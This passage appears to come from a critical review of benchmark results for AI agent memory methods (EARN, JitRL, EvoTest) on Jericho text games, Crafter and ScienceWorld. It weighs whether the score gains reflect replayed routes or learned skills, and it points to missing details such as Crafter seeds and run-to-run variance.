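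|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Deephome* | 23.0 | 14.8 | 15.0 | 13.5 |
| *Detective* | 340.0 | 310.0 | 310.0 | 90.0 |
| *Zork I* | 54.0 | 47.5 | 41.0 | 41.3 |
| *Zork III* | 5.0 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| ZTUU | 27.0 | 0.0 | 8.8 | 7.5 |

The paper's description of the experiment names *Zork II*, but its tables and appendix name *Zork I*. In *Zork I*, 54 points is 15% of the maximum, but it is a good score for such a short game, since the walkthrough has 63 points after 50 steps.

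In Crafter, each attempt lasted up to 100 steps and the model received images as well as text. The scores are numbers of achievements out of 22, again averaged over the last four attempts:

| Attempts | EARN | JitRL | EvoTest | Past transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.8 | 5.8 | 6.5 | 7.0 |
| 20 | 9.0 | 6.8 | 6.0 | 8.3 |
| 30 | 8.5 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 4.0 |

After 20 attempts, EARN led its best rival by a total of three achievements across four games, which could easily be luck. The model with past transcripts averaged 8.3 after 20 attempts but 4.0 after 30, so scores can change a great deal for no obvious reason. The study also has no Crafter results for a model without memory, so it does not show how much any of these methods gained from practice.

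The Last-4 measure favors EARN because it covers exactly the attempts in which EARN replays its best route, while the other methods keep choosing their actions one at a time. In the Jericho runs of 50 attempts, EARN matched its own best score in every one of the last four attempts on all five games, while EvoTest did so 55% of the time. Another method may therefore have found a good route earlier but failed to repeat it. Any of these methods could store its best route and replay it at the end. Giving them all this ability would show whether EARN is also better at finding points.

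The experiment without replay helps to answer this. Sun and colleagues ran it on two games, with 30 attempts of 30 steps:

| Version | ZTUU | *Zork III* |
|---|---|---|
| Full EARN | 20.8 | 4.0 |
| No replay | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| No credit from the best of five attempts | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| No credit from every attempt | 16.5 | 5.0 |
| Both kinds of credit, in a different balance | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| JitRL | 6.3 | 2.5 |

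Without replay, EARN still scored higher than JitRL, so its way of assigning credit probably helps too. The size of each effect is very uncertain. In the fifth row, changing one setting of the full method from 0.85 to 0.5 lowered scores as much as removing replay did. The researchers did not report how much scores varied between repeated runs, and they did not test *Zork I* or Crafter without replay.

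Replay also saves computation, because the model does not have to propose actions while EARN follows a stored route. In the last four attempts on Jericho, replay avoided 79% to 86% of the model calls for proposing actions. Over a whole run, the saving was 5% to 12%.

### Repeating a route and learning a skill

An agent that scores higher after repeated attempts at a game may have memorized a route or learned a skill. "Go north, open the window, go in" is a route, and it works only if the game starts in the same place and the window hasn't moved. "Take a light before going underground" is closer to a skill because it would help in many games.

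Because Jericho's worlds are fixed, an agent can easily succeed by reusing a route, especially when every attempt starts from the same position. The EvoTest paper acknowledges that its strategies are a form of overfitting and might fail if, for example, a key were in a different room. Similarly, the "echo" command that JitRL learns is useful in only one room of one game.

Routes can still be valuable. If a company wants an agent to repeat the same task every day, one that finds a reliable method and sticks to it would be more useful than one that keeps experimenting. EARN's checks are a sensible precaution because they stop the replay when something has changed.

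Other experiments in these studies offer some evidence of skill. Li and colleagues tested JitRL on websites using only memories of other tasks. On a site for managing an online store, its success rate was 48.4%, compared with 37.0% for the model without memory. But a model with old transcripts in its prompt reached 47.8%, so most of this benefit did not depend on JitRL's method. Li and colleagues did not run a similar test on Jericho, in which an agent would practice on one game and then play another.

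EARN also played ScienceWorld, the collection of school science tasks, with objects or materials that changed between attempts. It did clearly better than the other methods on two tasks about electrical conductivity, averaging 74.0 and 77.5 points after 20 attempts, while JitRL averaged 60.0 on both. Replaying a complete stored route would often fail in these tasks, so EARN probably learned something more general about how to do them. On the other three tasks, it mostly tied with the best of the other methods.

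Crafter could provide a stronger test because it normally creates a new map for every episode. But Sun and colleagues do not give the seeds they used for Crafter, even in the appendix, and they do not say whether the map stayed the same between attempts. The meaning of the result depends on this:

- **If the map stayed the same**, EARN could learn where the trees, stone and coal were and replay a route to them. The 9.0 achievements would then say little about how well it would play on another map.
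- **If the map changed**, a stored route would soon stop matching the screen. EARN's credits would rarely apply either, because in Crafter they count only when the situation matches a recorded one exactly. A lead over the other methods would have to come from records of earlier play in the prompt, or from chance.

The scores do not show whether the Crafter map changed between attempts. EARN's last four games did not all have the same score after 10 or 30 attempts, so it cannot have replayed one complete route in all of them. That could happen on a changing map, or on a fixed map if the route ended early and the model chose the remaining actions. The share of actions that EARN replayed in Crafter would help to distinguish these cases, but the paper reports that share only for Jericho.

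To test skill directly, researchers could have an agent practice on one set of Crafter maps and then play on new maps, once with its memory and once without. They could run a similar test in *Zork I* by changing the random seed between attempts, so that the thief turned up in different places. That change lowered the trained agent XTX's average score by about a third.
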